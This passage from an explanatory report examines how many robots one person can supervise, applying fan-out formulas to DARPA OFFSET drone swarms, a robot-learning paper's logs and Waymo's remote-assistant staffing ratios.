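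In the three-robot experiment, people did better than predicted because the robots could stand in for one another, while the prediction treated each robot's work as separate. Neither better timing nor a better account of the operator's expectations would remove this error. The same kind of error is likely wherever robots share a pool of jobs, at least when the operator is overloaded.

The tests also differ in how far the predictions went beyond the data they were based on. Crandall and colleagues predicted the results of new people, but only for teams of three. Crandall and Cummings covered four team sizes, with the same people throughout. In the escape room games, players give their estimates in the same rounds in which the software counts the active robots, so a designer who wanted to use the new model before building a team would first have to predict how well future operators will judge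 the robots.

Crandall and Cummings's wait times and Perkins's mismatch partly describe the same lost time. The operator who left each robot for 60 seconds when it ran for only 30 overestimated its running time by 30 seconds, so each robot waited 30 seconds. A designer who corrected the equation for both would subtract those 30 seconds twice.

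## What field exercises and working fleets can show

In a working fleet, operators decide when to return to a robot, so the records have the bias that Crandall's random neglect periods largely prevented. Fleet owners also rarely state the lowest performance they would accept. Field records therefore can't give a neglect time in the original sense, but they can show how many robots one person directed under real conditions and what took up that person's time.

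### Swarms in a mock town

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid two teams to build swarms of small drones and ground robots under its OFFSET program. The final exercise was in November 2021 at Fort Campbell in Tennessee, on a training site with about 45 buildings. The swarms searched for printed markers that stood for people, bombs and pieces of intelligence. Some markers had a radio device that could disable a nearby robot.

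Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, describe the Northrop Grumman team's system, which let one operator run 174 vehicles at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. They cite the fan-out formula to explain their design. Earlier work had suggested a person could command 8 to 12 robots, so they concluded their operator would have to command groups. The figure of 174 did not come from the formula, and they report no neglect or interaction times.

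The operator sketched areas and routes on a map and assigned "tactics" to them, and the software chose the robots. In one run, nine tactics sent out every available vehicle. They were three timers, one scan by fixed-wing aircraft, three scans by quadcopters and two deployments of ground robots. The operator entered this opening plan before the run began, so the robots' first instructions took no operator time during the run.

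It is less clear how many of the 174 were doing useful work later on. Taranta and colleagues report that hardware faults and too little automation sometimes kept the operator from creating new work, which left robots idle. Position errors also made it hard for the ground robots to enter buildings, so the team mostly did reconnaissance. The figure of 174 is therefore the size of the team, and Olsen and Wood's count of active robots would probably have been lower.

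The operator also had a lot of help. A commander decided what the swarm should do, an engineer watched for faulty robots and network problems, and an operations officer led eight or nine people who set out, recovered and repaired the vehicles. Including the operator, the team had 12 or 13 people, or about 14 vehicles per person. Taranta and colleagues expect to need fewer field staff as the hardware improves. But the engineer's work still matters for fan-out, because diagnosing a faulty robot counts as interaction time in the equation. The operator could run more robots partly because the engineer did some of that work.

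### One command for several robots

The second OFFSET team, led by Raytheon BBN, had a fleet of 183 vehicles, 139 of them drones. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, describe one of the team's most common tactics, in which the commander only has to choose a building and five drones inspect it. Four look at the sides and the fifth at the roof.

If one command takes IT seconds and starts g robots, each robot uses only IT/g seconds of the operator's time. The operator can run 1 + NT/IT groups, so the number of robots is

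FO = g × (NT + IT)/IT.

Suppose the commander needs 20 seconds to order a group of five drones to carry out an inspection, or 4 seconds per drone, and the drones then work for 10 minutes. The batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, but the 20 seconds is invented. The fan-out is 31 groups, or 155 drones, with 150 working and 5 waiting for their command. If the commander had to instruct each drone separately, and each instruction also took 20 seconds, the fan-out would be 31 drones.

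Taranta and colleagues describe the same effect as a reduction in "amortized interaction time". Putting the reduced time straight into the usual formula, as 1 + NT/(IT/g), gives 151 drones instead of 155, because it counts four of the five drones in a group as neglected while the operator commands the fifth, although all five are getting the same command. The result is always g − 1 robots too low, which matters more when the groups are large and the neglect time is short.

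Stuck robots reduce this gain, as in the earlier example with groups of five, and also limit how large it can get. Suppose one drone in five gets stuck on each flight and needs 30 seconds of separate attention. This adds an average of 6 seconds per drone, so each takes 10 seconds, and the commander can keep only 60 in the air on 10-minute flights. With groups of 25, the shared command takes less than a second per drone, and the number rises to about 88. It can't exceed 600/6, or 100, however large the groups are. Beyond a certain point, making robots get stuck less often raises fan-out more than enlarging the groups.

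Drones got stuck at Fort Campbell, often because of one another. DARPA deliberately kept the launch area small, and satellite positioning could be wrong by up to 5 metres, more than ten times the width of a drone. According to Brown and Adams, a drone whose path was blocked had to hover while it looked for another route, which drained its battery. The drones were therefore not independent, and a larger swarm could create more work per drone.

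### How hard the commanders worked

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the Raytheon team's two commanders. Each wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town, and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. Software combined these measurements with speech and background noise to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100. An estimate of 60 or more counted as overload.

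Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates reached that level, or about 3%, which is half an hour in 17 hours. The commanders also completed their missions often enough for Adams and colleagues to answer the question in their title with a plain yes.

The commander had a much harder period than the average suggests on 16 November, when he or she tried, with visitors watching, to launch all 91 real vehicles at once and keep as many as possible moving. In the first 35 minutes, 16.2% of the estimates were in the overload range. The longest continuous overload came a little later and lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active, which were out of action and which drones needed new batteries. Launching the prepared plan had taken seconds, but writing new orders, some of them for blocked vehicles, coincided with other peaks.

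This fits the calculation above, in which the shared command takes little of the operator's time and the exceptions take much more. It also supports Olsen and Goodrich's view that understanding the situation is the main limit on fan-out, though the evidence comes from only one shift with one commander.

The workload estimates are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload with an average from a model of another task. One commander considered visual work the largest part of the job, which suggests that the peaks could have been higher than estimated. Stress, however, inflated the estimates. On the visitors' day, the software reported high physical workload for a commander who was not physically active enough to explain it. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so a newly trained soldier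 might find the same swarm much harder to run.

Low workload would not show that the robots were well supervised, because ground robots that had finished a task waited in place for another, and a commander who had forgotten about them would have felt no extra strain. On 16 November, 74 different real vehicles went out in the first 35 minutes, many more than once, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles after the team had added 30 simulated ones. These figures count every vehicle that took part during a period, so fewer may have been active at any one moment. In the largest deployment, with 140 real and 60 simulated vehicles, the two commanders worked together.

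In an article from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments. The comparison is apt because the team wrote its mission plans in advance and tried them out in simulation. The workload data include none of that time.

### From one robot's logs to a team of ten

The 2026 robot-learning paper *Reverse to Advance*, the source of the earlier test-tube example, estimates a team's demands from one robot's logs for four tasks. In one task, a robot arm learns to put a disk on a rod, partly by taking disks off and reversing the recorded movements. After each attempt, the robot tries to reset the scene itself. If the reset fails, the robot stops and a person puts things back.

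The estimate multiplies the number of robots, N, by the ratio of help to autonomous running time:

load = N × (time spent helping)/(autonomous time).

The last column of the table adds the largest number of robots whose average load would stay within 100%.

| Task | Autonomous time | Help | Load from ten robots | Most robots within 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 2,472 s | 21 s | 8.5% | 117 |
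| Mouse | 1,909 s | 45 s | 23.6% | 42 |
| Brush | 1,030 s | 23 s | 22.3% | 44 |
| Test tube | 1,365 s | 42 s | 30.8% | 32 |

For the disk task, one robot takes up 21/2,472 of the operator's time, or 0.85%. Ten take up 8.5%, and the load reaches 100% at 2,472/21, or about 117.7 robots. Robot attention demand is calculated over the whole cycle, as 21/2,493, which gives a fan-out of 118.7. The difference of one robot is the same as in the earlier comparison between NT/IT and 1 + NT/IT.

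This is not enough evidence to justify giving one person 117 robots. The paper's warning about simultaneous alerts and waiting times applies even more strongly to a team of that size. The paper proposes staggering the robots' work and letting them queue for help, so that only the waiting robot has to stop, but it does not test this.

The 21 seconds may also leave out much of the interaction. The robot's automatic reset failed in 20% of cycles in the disk task. If it failed equally often in the 60 episodes that the robot ran by itself, the operator spent less than 2 seconds on each of 12 failures. The operator could move a disk in that time, but could hardly also notice the problem, walk over and see what went wrong. If these steps took another 10 seconds each time, the total would be 141 seconds, ten robots would take up 57% of the operator's time, and the limit would fall from 117 robots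 to 17.

Other omissions bias the estimate in the opposite direction. It assumes that all the robots collect data at the same time, but each run involved almost 11 hours of computer training, compared with 41 minutes of autonomous operation. A team that alternated between training and operation would rarely have ten robots moving at once. The estimate is most useful for comparing tasks, and even then the disk task's large advantage depends on those 21 seconds.

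### Remote assistants for driverless cars

Driverless taxi companies employ people to advise their cars remotely. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 such assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant.

When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to any free assistant, since assistants do not watch particular cars. The car continues to drive itself while it waits, and it can reject the answer. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo states that an exchange typically lasts seconds and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone answers. Other companies have similar arrangements. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's driverless trucks should stay safe even if nobody responds, for example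 by pulling off the freeway.

A late answer therefore matters less than it does for a robot standing in front of a tree, and it may not matter at all if the car has already found its own way past the obstacle. But an assistant who has started to study the scene has still spent time on it, so such questions can reduce fan-out as false alarms do.

A short exchange can fail to restore a robot's performance if the operator's answer is wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The car was acting on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

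Waymo's figures put an upper limit on how much help the cars receive. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of attention a week. In that time the cars make more than 400,000 trips and drive more than 4 million miles, so they receive at most about 106 seconds of attention per trip, or 11 per mile. The actual amount is lower because the assistants are not always busy and also do other work, such as checking whether a car is clean.

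### Why a staffing ratio is not a fan-out

The figure of 43 cars per assistant includes cars that are parked, charging or under repair. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour for the whole fleet. If a car averages 15 miles an hour while driving, about 1,590 cars are on the move at an average moment, or 23 per assistant. At 25 miles an hour, the number is only 14. (Waymo does not give an average speed, so both are assumptions.)

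An outsider cannot work out the fan-out from the size of the fleet and the number of staff alone, even when there are 23 moving cars per assistant. If each car needed 20 seconds of help after every 30 minutes of driving, the fan-out would be 91 and the assistants would be busy about a quarter of the time. If each needed 12 seconds after every 5 minutes, the fan-out would be 26 and they would be busy 87% of the time.

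Sharing the work can also reduce the number of staff a company needs. Suppose requests arrive at random, handling times are exponentially distributed with an average of 10 seconds, and every assistant is busy 70% of the time. If each assistant has their own group of cars, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 23 seconds. If ten assistants share all the requests, the average wait is less than 1 second, although they are just as busy. A company with a shared pool can therefore assign more cars per person without making the cars wait longer. However, the assistants won't remember what a particular car was doing, so they have to work out each situation afresh.

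Waymo's assistants are not completely interchangeable, because each is allowed to answer only the types of request they have trained for. The 70 also include specialists who deal with collisions and the police. Such cases could occupy one person for much longer than a question about a blocked lane, and the company needs these specialists on duty even when there are none to handle.

Companies also staff for busy periods. Waymo records requests by city and time of day to make sure it has enough people. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer cars available if necessary, so the number of cars depends on the number of staff as well as the reverse. A ratio of cars to staff that works on a busy Friday night will leave people idle at other times, and a weekly average is a poor guide to the ratio in busy or quiet periods.

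Regulators sometimes set the ratio of operators to vehicles. According to Human Progress, Chinese authorities long required about one remote operator for every three cars, partly for safety and partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, and have since relaxed the rule. A company that followed it would have needed that many operators even if each could have supervised thirty cars.

The number of cars per assistant also depends on who counts as staff. Covering 70 posts day and night takes about 294 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Waymo would then have about 10 cars per employed assistant, compared with 43 per assistant on duty. Neither figure is a fan-out, but the first is more relevant to the payroll and the second to the limits of attention.

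A staffing ratio can be higher than the fan-out if many cars are parked or the company is willing to let them wait. To calculate the fan-out, a researcher would need to know how long the cars drive between requests, how much of an assistant's time each request takes and how long a car can acceptably wait. Waymo logs every interaction and measures how long its assistants take, so it probably has most of this information. But Markey's office asked seven companies how often their cars receive help, and all seven refused to say.
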